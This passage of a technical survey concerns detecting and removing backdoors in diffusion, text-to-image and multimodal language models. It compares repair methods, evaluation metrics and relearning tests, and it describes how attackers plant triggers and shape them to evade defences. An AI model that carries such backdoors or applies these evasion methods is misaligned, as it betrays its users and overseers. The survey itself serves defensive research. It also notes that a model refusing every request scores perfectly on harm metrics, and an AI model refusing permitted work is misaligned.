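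One of its tests against an informed attacker is consistent with this. To evade a search that looks only at step T, the attacker left that step clean and trained the backdoor from step T − 1 onwards. The backdoor did not work. An and colleagues conclude that step T failed to pass on the shift that the next step needed. But the arithmetic suggests that nearly all of the trigger would have reached step T − 1 anyway, so the clean training at step T may have weakened the backdoor in the neighbouring steps.

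The best evidence on how to distribute a repair across sampling steps comes from prompt triggers, where training only on the steps most affected by the backdoor took fewer updates than training on all of them. *Backdoor Sentinel* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) locates the steps at which a backdoored model's predictions change abruptly and trains only in a window around them. For a backdoor triggered by a sentence, the window was the first 20% of sampling. Fifty updates in that window reduced the ASR to zero, while fifty updates spread over all steps left it at 42%. With 200 updates, training on all steps also reduced the ASR to 0.3%, but images for clean prompts were somewhat worse.

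For alignment, this means a defender does not need training examples from every step, but the weight change has to undo the backdoor at every step where it acts. None of these papers measures whether updates from different steps point in the same direction. If they conflict, repairing the model at some steps could leave the backdoor working at others.

### Weak triggers, other targets and newer models

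All four inversion methods assume the attacker adds one fixed offset to the starting noise. An offset that varied with the noise, or a trigger that rearranged the noise instead of adding to it, would not fit their equations. The methods that rely on λₜ also need the shift to follow a known schedule, or one the defender can imitate with a surrogate trigger.

The tested attacks mostly connect one trigger to one image, and detectors that look for identical pictures have difficulty when a model has several targets. When Truong and Le planted three targets in each model, checking the similarity of the generated pictures classified only 66% of models correctly, while checking the recovered trigger classified 98% correctly. With triggers designed to resemble Gaussian noise, the picture check was 97% accurate and the trigger check 47%. Using both checks gave about 98% accuracy in each case. These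 figures are for detection, and Elijah's removal has not been tested in the same way.

Very faint triggers are also a problem. Mo and colleagues found that TERD works less well when the attacker scales the trigger down to a tenth of its size, but considered this harmless because such attacks also spoiled the model's ordinary images. This weakness may no longer be harmless, because Truong and Le (2026) report in *TooBad* that a faint trigger optimised for the model evades current defences without spoiling ordinary images.

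The models are small by current standards. Nearly all measurements of trigger recovery come from CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide, and the larger tests use faces at up to 256 pixels. Searching through 50 steps of a large text-to-image model would take far more memory, and the user's prompt would affect every prediction.

Newer generators often use flow matching, in which the network predicts a velocity that moves noise along a smooth path to a picture. In the simplest version, the path is a straight line and the velocity is the noise minus the picture. If an attacker shifted the starting noise, the backdoored network would have to predict ε + r − x*, while an ideal clean network would predict ε + r minus the average training picture. Both predictions contain the whole trigger, so Elijah's factor of one half would no longer distinguish them, and a defender would have to look for the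 attacker's image in the prediction.

No noise-trigger inversion method in this line of work has been tried on flow-matching image models. The closest study from 2026, *FlowHijack*, plants backdoors in flow-matching models that control robots. Fine-tuning on clean data failed to remove them, and the paper suggests this may be because the backdoor occupies a small set of directions in the weights that clean training barely changes. If so, the backdoor would be nearly orthogonal to the clean task. A targeted repair should do the least damage in that case, provided the defender can find the trigger.

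## Prompt triggers in text-to-image and multimodal diffusion models

Most people who use an image generator never change the starting noise, but all of them write a prompt. Triggers in the prompt are hard to find because the defender must again search over text. However, a defender who knows the trigger can delete it from the prompt and see what the model generates without it. Two published unlearning methods rely on comparing outputs with and without the trigger, which works well only if the trigger has no meaning of its own.

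### From prompt to picture

A text-to-image model has two main parts. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of embeddings, one for each token. The denoising network, often of a type called a U-Net, then reads these embeddings through its cross-attention layers while it removes noise. Each such layer computes

A = softmax(Q · Kᵀ / √d)

and passes on A · V. Q holds one vector for each position in the image, K and V hold one vector each for every token, and d is the length of the vectors in Q and K. Each row of A adds up to 1 and divides one position's attention among the tokens. A therefore determines where in the image a word has an effect, and V determines what that effect is. Two weight matrices compute K and V from the text embeddings.

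A backdoor can be in the text encoder or the denoising network. Rickrolling attacks the text encoder, using a trigger character such as the Cyrillic "о", which looks just like the Latin letter. According to *Tuning Just Enough* (2026), the attacker fine-tunes the encoder until a prompt with this character has the same embedding as a target prompt. Other attacks change the denoising network. BadT2I does this with poisoned training data. EvilEdit needs no training and instead edits the matrices that produce K and V, so that the network treats a phrase such as "beautiful dog" as "zebra".

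The backdoor's location limits which repairs can work. If a backdoored encoder gives the triggered prompt the same embeddings as an ordinary prompt for the target, the denoising network receives the same input in both cases. No change to that network can correct the triggered prompt's image without spoiling the ordinary prompt's image, so the defender has to repair the encoder. Newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3 have several encoders to check.

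A backdoor's location in the model also affects how well it survives other edits. *Erased but Not Forgotten* (2025) planted backdoors in Stable Diffusion 1.4 before applying methods that erase a concept, such as the face of the actor Morgan Freeman. The triggers could still bring the face back, and backdoors planted deeper in the model survived erasure better.

### Why noise defences miss a trigger word

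Elijah, the defence that An and colleagues built for noise triggers, searches for an offset in the starting noise. A prompt trigger does not change that noise, so the search has no offset to recover, even if the defender adds the trigger word to the prompt. With ordinary prompts, the backdoor also stays inactive during the search. The benchmark *BackdoorDM* (2025) tests Elijah and TERD only on models that take no prompt, and uses other defences for text-to-image models.

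Defences against prompt triggers look at how the image develops during denoising. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (2026) rescales the cross-attention and finds that the model's response to this changes differently over the denoising steps for triggered and ordinary prompts. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small predictor on ordinary prompts only. The predictor takes summary statistics of the attention, the partly denoised image and the predicted noise at one step, and predicts the same statistics at the next. The defence treats a prompt as suspicious if the actual statistics differ too much from the predicted ones.

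Li and colleagues find the trigger itself by replacing each word of a suspicious prompt with several bland words and measuring how far the anomaly score falls. If it falls a lot, they treat the word as part of the trigger. This requires a suspicious prompt, so it helps a defender who monitors a running service more than one who has only downloaded a model. The two unlearning methods need its output because both assume that the defender knows the trigger.

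### Distilling the model's own clean output

*Sealing The Backdoor*, by Aravindan, Jha and colleagues, uses the backdoored model as its own teacher. The model still generates a normal image when the prompt lacks the trigger, so training pushes its response to a triggered prompt towards its response to the same prompt without the trigger. Chapagain and colleagues later applied the same idea to text classifiers.

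For each pair of prompts, let P be the noise that the model predicts and M its cross-attention maps, which show how strongly each image position attends to each token. The loss is

L = (1 − α) · mean of (P_clean − P_triggered)² + α · mean of (M_clean − M_triggered)²

The left-hand term corrects the output, and the right-hand term is meant to focus the correction on the trigger. Training changes only the U-Net, where BadT2I puts its backdoor. The defender needs the weights and the trigger phrase, but not the original training data or a clean model.

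The clean prompt does not contain the trigger's tokens, so it has no attention map for them. Aravindan and colleagues tried three substitutes for the missing map. Random noise scatters the trigger's attention over the picture, and a black image suppresses it. The third substitute was the maps of random words put in the trigger's place.

The researchers tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with two BadT2I backdoors. One draws a patch in the top left corner, and the other turns the whole picture black and white. They call these the pixel and style backdoors after their target behaviour, but the trigger is text in both. People judged the results on 100 triggered prompts. The table shows the share of pictures without the target behaviour.

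| Repair | Corner patch | Black and white |
|---|---|---|
| Matching predicted noise only | 97% | 90% |
| With attention maps, noise as substitute | 100% | 85% |
| With attention maps, black image as substitute | 98% | 93% |
| With attention maps, random words as substitute | 45% | 76% |
| Fine-tuning on the original images with triggered prompts | 97% | 81% |
| Concept erasure | 20% | 59% |

The headline results of 100% and 93% come from different versions of the method. A defender who didn't know the target behaviour would have to choose one version for both. Most of the benefit comes from matching the predicted noise, since the best attention maps add only three pictures out of 100 in each column. However, the researchers report that including attention keeps pictures closer to the original model's.

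With α set to 1, which matches only the attention maps, every picture in a smaller test still showed the patch. This makes sense if the backdoor depends on the values V as well as the attention maps A, because matching the maps changes where a token acts without correcting what it contributes.

The loss corrects the response to triggered prompts, but no term preserves the response to clean prompts. It therefore does not enforce the alignment principle of Zhu and colleagues, under which unlearning should leave the clean task unaffected. In the two-weight example used earlier for classifiers, training on the triggered input alone also halved the output on the clean one. An automatic image-quality score did not fall after the repair, so the damage may be small in practice. The obvious counterpart to Elijah's extra term for unshifted noise would be a term that matches the model to a frozen copy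 on clean prompts.

The defender does not need the whole trigger. In one experiment, where the trigger was the phrase "New Trigger", training with only "New" removed the patch from 99% of pictures, and training with only "Trigger" removed it from 95%. As with the patches that Neural Cleanse reconstructs, an imperfect copy can be enough. But "new" is an ordinary word, and a model that had learned to ignore it would draw the wrong thing for "a new car next to an old one". The experiment did not test for this.

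### Spatial Attention Unlearning

Four months earlier, the same five researchers had published a different method. Jha, Aravindan and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Defense in Diffusion Models via Spatial Attention Unlearning*, look for the region of the picture that the trigger affects and replace it. (Shared Adversarial Unlearning, the classifier defence with the same initials, is unrelated.) The method works on latents, the compressed form in which Stable Diffusion stores an image while denoising it:

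1. It averages the latents of many clean pictures and of many triggered ones. The size of the difference at each position gives a map of the trigger's effect.
2. It compares the latents of a new picture with this map. Positions with high similarity form a primary mask m₁, and a blurred version of the similarity gives a wider secondary mask m₂.
3. It combines the triggered latents h_p with clean latents h_c:

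h = h_p · (1 − m₁) · (1 − m₂) + α · h_c · m₁ + (α / 2) · h_c · m₂

4. It blurs the result slightly to hide the seams.

The weights in the blending formula do not add up to 1. Where both masks equal 1, the result is 1.5 · α · h_c, so α would have to be 2/3 to reproduce the clean latents. With that value, positions covered only by the secondary mask receive a third of the clean latents and nothing else. The formula was supposed to correct these positions more gently, but it removes most of their content.

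Despite the method's name, none of its published equations changes the model's weights. They edit one picture at a time, so the backdoor remains, and a user who runs the model without the edit gets the patch. The method also needs clean latents for the picture it is correcting. A defender who knows the trigger can get these by deleting it from the prompt, but that already produces the clean picture, so there is little reason to blend it with the bad one.

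Jha and colleagues report that the method removed the corner patch from every one of more than 100 pictures. For the black-and-white backdoor, they give no figure and describe the result as partial mitigation. This backdoor changes the whole picture, so there is no particular region to replace. The later method matches the predicted noise, which doesn't require finding a region, and this is probably why it works better on this backdoor.

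### When the trigger is an ordinary phrase

Aravindan and colleagues justify their training target by noting that trigger terms usually have nothing to do with the rest of the prompt. This is true of an invisible character, but not of EvilEdit's "beautiful dog". Take the prompt "a beautiful dog on a beach", for which the backdoored model draws a zebra. The defender could train towards at least three different pictures:

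| Source of the training target | Picture |
|---|---|
| The backdoored model, with "beautiful dog" deleted | A beach with no dog |
| The backdoored model, with only "beautiful" deleted | A dog, though not necessarily a beautiful one |
| A clean model, with the full prompt | A beautiful dog |

If the trigger were meaningless, the top and bottom rows would show much the same picture, but here only the bottom row matches the prompt. The middle row is a reasonable compromise if the backdoor activates only when both words are present. However, the defender must know which part of the phrase can be dropped, and this approach would not work if the trigger were "dog" alone.

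In *Backdoor Sentinel*, Wang and colleagues make this objection to both unlearning methods, though they did not test either one. They did test UCE, an editing method that changes the cross-attention weights so that the model treats "beautiful dog" as an empty string. Their own repair takes the picture from a reference model instead. They expand one suspicious prompt into 100 longer ones that still contain it word for word, and have a clean Stable Diffusion 1.4 draw each one. They then add noise ε to these pictures and train the backdoored model to predict it from the full triggered prompt:

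‖ M(x_ref,t, t, c) − ε ‖² + 0.1 · cos( M(x_ref,t, t, c), M(x_bad,t, t, c) )

Here c is the triggered prompt, x_ref,t is the noised reference picture and x_bad,t is a noised picture from the backdoored model. The left-hand term trains the model to associate this prompt with a picture of a dog. The other term increases the difference between the model's predictions for the two pictures.

The table gives the results for "beautiful dog". The distances measure how much the pictures differ statistically from the clean model's, so lower is better.

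| Repair | ASR | Distance on triggered prompts | Distance on prompts without dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 134.5 | 36.3 |
| UCE | 0.6% | 116.1 | 112.4 |
| *Backdoor Sentinel* | 4% | 60.1 | 44.4 |

UCE has the lower ASR but is the worse repair. It removes the zebra, but the images are almost as far from the clean model's as they were before the repair, and prompts unrelated to dogs also give much worse results.

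The second term in the loss is harder to justify as a return to clean behaviour, since a clean model would not be expected to make opposite predictions for a dog and a zebra. In practice, however, it lowers the ASR considerably. With the first term alone, the ASR was still 18.7% for "beautiful dog", and it was 43.9% instead of zero for a one-character BadT2I trigger.

The reference model can be a different model from the one under repair. Wang and colleagues also used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to repair the larger SDXL, which reduced the ASR of the "beautiful dog" backdoor from 65.1% to 5.5%. But this trains SDXL to imitate an older model's pictures for these prompts, whereas complete unlearning would restore the pictures of a clean SDXL. Since the training label is only the noise the defender adds, real photographs of dogs on beaches with suitable captions should also work, without a reference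 model.

### Rewriting the prompt instead of the weights

*PEPPER* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2025) leaves the image generator unchanged and uses a language model, GPT-4.1 in the main experiments, to rewrite every prompt before it reaches the generator. The language model is instructed to substitute words that differ in meaning but look the same in a picture, such as "beige beverage" for "latte coffee", and to add a few harmless details. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger or have access to the generator's weights.

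The design rests on two observations about prompt triggers. One is that close synonyms often still work. When EvilEdit used "beautiful cat" as the trigger for a zebra, "pretty neko" also produced one. For another EvilEdit trigger, "mb pen", replacing words with synonyms or asking for a simple paraphrase left the ASR at 99% or more, while PEPPER reduced it to 1%. The backdoor evidently responds to phrases close in meaning to the trigger, much as a classifier's backdoor can respond to triggers that the attacker never used. An unlearning method that trains on one exact phrase should therefore also be tested on similar phrases, but neither of the two methods above was.

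Many triggers are also less effective in longer prompts. The table shows the ASR without any defence, first for short prompts such as "a photo of" followed by the trigger, then for 100 ordinary captions with the trigger added. The last column shows the ASR on the same captions after rewriting.

| Attack and trigger | Short prompts | Long prompts | Long prompts with PEPPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling, a look-alike character | 100% | 67% | 0% |
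| Textual Inversion, "beautiful car" | 100% | 30% | 0% |
| EvilEdit, "beautiful cat" | 100% | 2% | 3% |
| VillanDiffusion, "sks" | 56% | 43% | 3% |
| VillanDiffusion, "latte coffee" | 97% | 100% | 81% |

Chew and colleagues attribute the effect of caption length to the attention matrix, where a trigger gets a smaller share of each row when it competes with more meaningful words. This explanation fits EvilEdit, which almost stops working in long captions even without PEPPER. It does not fit VillanDiffusion's "latte coffee" trigger, which works just as well in long captions. VillanDiffusion was designed for captions of that length, so an attacker can apparently train a trigger to keep working despite the competing words.

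The zeros in the last column are weaker evidence of fragility than they appear, because a language model that rewrites a caption will normally drop a stray foreign character before it reaches the image generator. Triggers are harder to remove when the rewritten prompt has to express them in some form. "Latte coffee" survived in 81% of long captions and all short ones. In one published example, the rewriter turned it into a "creamy caramel-colored steamed milk beverage", which may still be close enough to coffee to activate the backdoor. "Beautiful cat" still worked in 32% of short prompts, where the rewriter produced phrases such as "an elegant feline".

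Rewriting a prompt also requires interpreting the trigger. Attackers use "sks" because it is a rare token with no obvious meaning to an image generator, but it is also the name of a rifle. PEPPER rewrote "a photo of sks" as a request for a collection of sporting rifles on a workbench. The user of a clean model might have wanted that, or might have typed the letters by mistake.

PEPPER also affects images generated from clean prompts, because it rewrites every prompt. For the Rickrolling model, the distance between generated and reference images on long clean captions rose from 23.4 to 31.8. Chew and colleagues attribute this increase mostly to small visual changes. They acknowledge that the backdoor remains in the weights, so anyone who can send a prompt directly to the model can still use it. PEPPER is therefore useful as a filter, and its results help identify which phrases an unlearning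 method should cover.

### Language models that fill in masked tokens

Multimodal diffusion language models take a picture and a question and write a text answer. They start with a row of masked tokens and fill them in over several steps, in any order, without using Gaussian noise. These models help show whether a defence works because of the kind of data that carries the trigger or because of the process that generates the output.

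Wan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models*, planted backdoors in two such models, LLaDA-V and LaViDa. The trigger, a black square in the image, made the model refuse to answer, begin its answer with a fixed string, or describe a dog as a boat. A defence against noise triggers would not work here, because the models take no random noise as input. Searching for suspicious words would not help either, because the trigger is in the image.

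Their defence, DiSP, assumes that the defender has the full training set but does not know which examples are poisoned or what the trigger is. It first finds the parts of each picture that most influence the answer. The model represents a picture as a few hundred or more visual tokens. With the whole answer still masked, DiSP estimates how much the predicted answer would change if a mask replaced visual token i:

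sᵢ = ½ · Δeᵢᵀ · Jᵢᵀ · F · Jᵢ · Δeᵢ

Here Δeᵢ is the difference between the token's embedding and the mask's, and Jᵢ describes how the logits for the answer's words respond to changes in that embedding. The matrix F = diag(p) − p·pᵀ, where p holds the predicted probabilities, converts changes in the logits into an approximate Kullback–Leibler divergence. A trigger that controls the answer should score highly.

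DiSP then masks the highest-scoring 30% of visual tokens in LLaDA-V and 50% in LaViDa, and uses the backdoored model to generate a new answer for every training example. Finally, it fine-tunes the model on the unmasked pictures with the new answers. The pictures with black squares stay in the training set, now paired with normal answers. The table shows the ASR.

| Model and target behaviour | Before | After DiSP | After training on the clean examples only |
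|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-V, refusal | 98.5% | 1.0% | 95.0% |
| LLaDA-V, fixed string | 92.5% | 0.5% | 74.5% |
| LLaDA-V, dog described as boat | 94.5% | 0.5% | 78.5% |
| LaViDa, refusal | 93.5% | 1.5% | 59.5% |
| LaViDa, fixed string | 93.5% | 0% | 0% |
| LaViDa, dog described as boat | 90.0% | 1.0% | 26.0% |

The last column gives results for a perfect filter that removes every poisoned example. DiSP does better in all but one case, where the two tie. As with image classifiers, training on clean examples alone often leaves much of the backdoor in place. Scores on a general benchmark stayed within about two points of the backdoored model's. DiSP also worked when the trigger was a patch of noise, four separate patches, or a second image blended over the whole picture.

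Choosing the right tokens to mask is essential. When Wan and colleagues masked random tokens or none, the attack success rate stayed at 88% or higher. They trained only the projector, the small component that passes visual information to the language model, both to plant the backdoors and to remove them. A backdoor spread through the language model might be harder to remove.

The results suggest that each part of the defence depends on something different. Retraining on triggered inputs with normal answers also works for classifiers and text-to-image models, so it does not seem to depend on the data type or the generation process. Masking part of the input relies on the data, because neighbouring parts of a picture usually share much of the same information. With 45% of the visual tokens masked, the models kept about 90% of their benchmark performance. Wan and colleagues attribute this tolerance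 to the generation process, since these models learn from partly masked sequences. Applying the same masks to a multimodal model that generates from left to right would test that explanation.

A trigger in the question would be a harder test of the method. Masking a nonsense word there does no harm, but masking a trigger such as "beautiful dog" would hide what the user was asking about, and the new answer would be poor training data.

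## How removal is tested when the output is text or an image

For text and images, the measured attack success rate depends on the rule used to recognise the target behaviour, so a poor rule can make a repair look better or worse than it is. Most published tests of generative models check only whether the target behaviour still appears, although complete unlearning requires more than removing it.

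### Scoring the target behaviour

Backdoor removal is easiest to score when the backdoor makes the model output a fixed string. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) study models that write text about a picture, with backdoors that make them write "you have been hacked lol" when the picture contains a trigger. They count an attack as successful if this phrase appears anywhere in the output, regardless of capitals. A normal caption will almost never contain the phrase, but a damaged backdoor that produces "you have been hacked" without the "lol" would count as removed.

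Other targets need looser rules. Besides string searches and a language detector, Bouger and colleagues use a sentiment classifier and a check for text in all capitals or all lower-case. These rules differ in strictness, so an ASR of 20% does not mean the same thing for each backdoor. A single capital letter makes a lower-case output fail, but an ordinary cheerful sentence can pass as positive sentiment.

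Bias is a matter of degree, so *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses another language model to score the responses. It also reports scores for a model without the backdoor. This baseline is necessary because both that model and the one doing the scoring can be biased too.

Untriggered prompts provide a similar check. Kim and colleagues report an accidental trigger rate, the share of untriggered prompts that produce the target behaviour. After their repair, NEEDLE, the four insult backdoors had an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.5% to 3% and accidental trigger rates of 2% to 3%. The trigger no longer made an insult more likely, but the models still occasionally insulted users without it. For each of these backdoors, at least one other defence reduced the accidental trigger rate to zero.

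Keyword matching, which Iwahana and colleagues use for harmful requests, counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a successful attack. Suppose the list includes "I'm sorry" and "I can't", and the request is for help breaking into a neighbour's house. The rule could misjudge three of these four invented responses:

| Response | Keyword rule | Correct judgement |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." | Refusal | Refusal |
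| "Breaking in is a crime. Talk to your neighbour instead." | Successful attack | Refusal |
| "I'm sorry you're locked out. Start with the back window." | Refusal | Successful attack |
| "the the the the the" | Successful attack | A broken model |

The rule gives an ASR of 50%, but the correct figure is 25%, and both successes it counts are mistakes. A language model used as a judge could tell these responses apart, but researchers would need to check a sample of its judgements by hand.

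For a diffusion model with one target image, a common rule measures the pixel-by-pixel distance between each generated picture and the target, and counts the attack as successful if the distance is below a threshold. A copy of the target shifted by a few pixels could exceed the threshold even though it looks the same to a person. The rule also misses a backdoor that now produces a different wrong image. *Diff-Cleanse* (2024) describes a repaired diffusion model in which the backdoor had changed instead of disappearing, much as a classifier's trigger can shift to another wrong class. Its method therefore prunes the network, and the paper reports an attack success rate of zero for every model after pruning.

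### What 99 prompts can establish

Of the nine models that Iwahana and colleagues repaired after training, two had no successful attacks on the 99 test requests and four had one. If the true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes in 99 independent trials is (1 − p)⁹⁹. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit of a 95% confidence bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/99) ≈ 3.0%

With one success, the limit rises to about 4.7%. Even zero successes are compatible with a backdoor that still works on one prompt in 33. An attacker who tried 50 different prompts against such a model would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent.

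Larger tests give tighter limits. If there were no successes on the 512 pictures that Yang and colleagues use, the limit would be 0.6%. With none on the 1,000 texts that Bouger and colleagues use, it would be 0.3%. To show that the rate is below 1%, a researcher needs 299 trials without a success. Each limit applies only to the training run tested and to prompts like those in the test, and it doesn't account for errors in the scoring rule.

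### Measuring side effects

A low attack success rate (ASR) can come from general damage to the model. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tested two repairs on a backdoor in the embedding layer, which converts tokens into numbers. Only Qwen-4B showed a noticeable fall in ASR under both repairs. The paper suggests that one repair, a pruning method called Antidote, may have weakened the model's output in general instead of removing the backdoor.

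Researchers usually look for such damage with benchmark scores. Kim and colleagues use tests of general knowledge, mathematics, common sense, science and instruction following, and add programming tests for the backdoors that affect code. But benchmark questions don't normally contain the trigger, so they can miss damage that appears only when particular words are present. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) study methods that make a language model forget dangerous or private knowledge, and find that a single word from the forgotten texts can disrupt the answer to an unrelated question. Some of these methods push the model's internal representations of the forgotten texts towards random values. The words in those texts then become associated with disruption, which in effect makes them triggers for a new backdoor.

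Backdoor repairs that train the model to respond normally to triggered prompts carry less of this risk, but gradient ascent also carries it. Inserting the trigger into benchmark questions would test for the problem and show whether a model has learned to ignore an ordinary word such as "new" where the word matters.

Divergence from the original outputs can detect changes that don't affect benchmark scores. A repair that does nothing gets a perfect score, so this measure has to be used with the ASR. An average over tokens can also hide a large change in a few responses. Because Kim and colleagues use the backdoored model as the reference, the measure penalizes a repair for undoing damage the attacker did to ordinary responses.

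A model that refuses every request gets a perfect harmful-response rate of zero. This metric therefore needs a matching test of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as asking how to kill a process on a computer.

These measures can also disagree. When Kim and colleagues applied NEEDLE to different layers of Gemma, editing the early layers as well looked better by ASR and safety but worse by the other two measures:

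| Layers edited | ASR | Rise in harmful responses | Loss in benchmark scores | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12–34 | 3% | 5.8 points | 0.2% | 0.05 |
| 1–34 | 0% | 2.1 points | 4.1% | 0.22 |

For images, the usual measure of quality is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). An image classifier converts each picture in two sets, often generated and real ones, into a list of features. If μ₁ and μ₂ are the average features of the two sets and Σ₁ and Σ₂ are their covariances, then

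FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

FID compares whole sets of images and doesn't use the prompts. If a repair made the model draw dogs for "cat" and cats for "dog", the FID could stay the same on a test with equal numbers of both prompts. Testers therefore also need a separate measure of whether each image matches its prompt.

### How researchers evaluate defences

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from major security and AI conferences. Over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, or on CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. About 58% of the papers considered an attacker who adapts to the defence. The ASR was reported in about 65% of papers at AI conferences and 80% at security conferences, but clean accuracy in only 48% and 39%, respectively. Few papers reported the defence's running time.

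The reviewers then ran more than 3,000 experiments on 15 defences (16 according to the abstract), using five attacks, four network designs and three image datasets. Many defences that worked on digits failed on ImageNet, where they either left the backdoor active or severely reduced the classifier's accuracy. I-BAU, one of the methods that BI-BAU builds on, was among those that severely reduced accuracy. Only Metasift, which screens the data before training, combined a near-zero ASR with high accuracy. Some defences also reduced the accuracy of models without a backdoor. In ten repetitions of one experiment, the ASR varied widely for more than half of the defences.

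The reviewers used each defence's default settings, which probably made some look worse than they would after tuning. They tested only image classifiers, so the failure rates can't be applied to language or diffusion models. But the generative studies have some of the same weaknesses, often relying on single training runs and a few small models. Yang and colleagues followed one of the review's recommendations by applying their repair to models without a backdoor, and those models largely kept their performance.

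### When the score depends on a reference answer

A model can pass a test for particular outputs and still behave unlike a clean model. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) examined this problem in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, using the language model Llama 3.1 8B and the text-to-image diffusion model Stable Diffusion 1.5. They studied the unlearning of facts and artistic styles, not backdoors. For comparison, they trained models that had never seen those facts or styles.

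The language model had learned facts about invented authors. A standard score compares the probabilities that the unlearned model and the comparison model assign to a reworded version of each correct answer, relative to wrong answers. The best score is zero. After gradient ascent on 1% of the data, the score improved from −20.7 to −5.0, but the model could still give the original answers word for word. The score was −31.1 when calculated with those original answers instead of the reworded ones.

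Cho and colleagues propose a measure that needs no reference answer. With C for the model that never saw the data and U for the unlearned one, it is

FADE = average over C's responses of log(C / U) + average over U's responses of log(U / C)

where C and U inside the logarithms are the probabilities the two models give to a response. This adds the Kullback–Leibler divergences in both directions, so it penalises both leftover bad responses and missing good ones. For diffusion models, the researchers approximate the probabilities from the errors in predicted noise. They also measure FADE between comparison models trained from different random seeds.

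None of the unlearning methods came close to that seed-to-seed difference. The table shows the results for removing Monet's style from the diffusion model, where "style avoided" is the share of pictures that a classifier did not label as Monet's.

| Model | Style avoided | FID | FADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0% | 49.0 | 84.4 |
| After ESD, an unlearning method | 100% | 63.0 | 180.9 |
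| Never trained on the style | 100% | 49.8 | 0.3 |

FID barely distinguishes a model trained on the style from a comparison model trained without it. The classifier gives ESD a perfect score, but as measured by FADE, ESD leaves the model further from the comparison model than it was before unlearning. When prompted for a style they weren't trained on, the comparison models produce images in a consistent but wrong style, whereas ESD produces images with no particular style.

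FADE could measure complete unlearning of a backdoor in the same way, with a never-backdoored model as C. But it should not replace the ASR, because it measures the distance from clean behaviour, not the harm that the difference causes. If Monet's style were the attacker's target, FADE alone would rank the unrepaired model above the repaired one, although a defender would much prefer a plain picture to the attacker's.

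### Does the backdoor come back?

Min and colleagues tested repaired image classifiers by retraining them on a few poisoned examples. Yang and colleagues appear to have published the only similar test on a generative model. Their defence, OrthoPurify, requires the public pretrained weights. The defender subtracts these from the suspect weights to get the change made by fine-tuning, then compares the main directions of that change with those from a few steps of clean fine-tuning. Directions more than 50 degrees from the clean ones probably carry the backdoor, so the defender removes them from the weight change.

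OrthoPurify reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to 0% for six attacks on each of two models, on both image captioning and question answering. The researchers then retrained repaired versions of one model, LLaVA-1.5, on 10 to 500 poisoned examples. Versions repaired by two pruning methods regained a high ASR with as few as 50 examples, while the ASR rose much more slowly in those repaired by OrthoPurify.

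Yang and colleagues conclude that an attacker has to rebuild the backdoor from scratch. To support this fully, they would need to take a clean model, one that never had the backdoor, and retrain it on the same examples as the repaired model. Suppose 50 examples raise the repaired model's ASR to 30%. If they also raise the clean model's ASR to 30%, the repair left the attacker no measurable advantage. If the clean model reaches only 2%, much of the backdoor remained. The published comparison includes the unrepaired model but no clean one.

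Other evidence from language models is less direct. In the replication of *Sleeper Agents*, the backdoor that returned after the pirate training did so without any new poisoned examples. A review of unlearning in language models, also titled *SoK* (2025), reports that forgotten knowledge can reappear after fine-tuning on other data. But relearning a fact may differ from relearning a response to a trigger.

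Tests of unlearning with a dummy backdoor also need to include the attacker's own trigger. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) studies a backdoored retriever, the model that finds documents for a search agent. Planting a dummy backdoor that led to one chosen document raised the dummy's success rate to 100%, and unlearning it lowered the rate to 0%, but the original backdoor persisted. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* had more success with models that carried up to four backdoors. Unlearning one known backdoor removed 52 of the 60 others, but a test of only the known trigger would have missed the remaining eight.

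No published test appears to retrain a repaired diffusion model on a few poisoned examples. The closest check comes from An and colleagues, who repeatedly searched for a working pattern after their repair.

### A test that matches the definition

A full test of whether unlearning is complete requires a comparison model that never had the backdoor. Researchers who plant a backdoor themselves can train this model from the same starting weights on the same data, replacing each poisoned example with a clean one. The replacements should not contain the trigger, because training the comparison model to respond normally to the trigger would make it unusually resistant to it. Training several comparison models with different random seeds would show how much clean models differ from one another.

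The test would then have four parts:

| Part | Procedure | Expected result after complete unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Original trigger | Measure the ASR and compare the output probabilities on triggered prompts | The repaired model differs from a twin no more than twins differ from each other |
| Unseen triggers | Try reworded or partial triggers, and run the same automatic search on both models | The search succeeds equally often on both |
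| Further training | Retrain both models on 10, 50 and 100 poisoned examples, and separately on clean data | The ASR rises at the same rate in both |
| General capability | Run benchmarks with and without the trigger, and harmful and harmless requests | Both models score the same |

The capability test for an image generator would use ordinary prompts, measure the FID, and check whether each image matches its prompt. Applying the same repair to a twin model without the backdoor would show how much of any damage comes from the repair.

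The tests with unseen triggers and further training go beyond the formal definition. A repair could pass the ASR test and fail any of the others, so the results should stay separate instead of going into one overall score.

Training a twin is practical when the backdoor comes from fine-tuning, since it takes one more fine-tuning run. For a backdoor planted in pretraining, it takes a second pretraining run, which limits the test to small models. The test also needs the trigger, so researchers can use it to find out which methods work on backdoors they planted, but not to certify that a particular downloaded model is clean.
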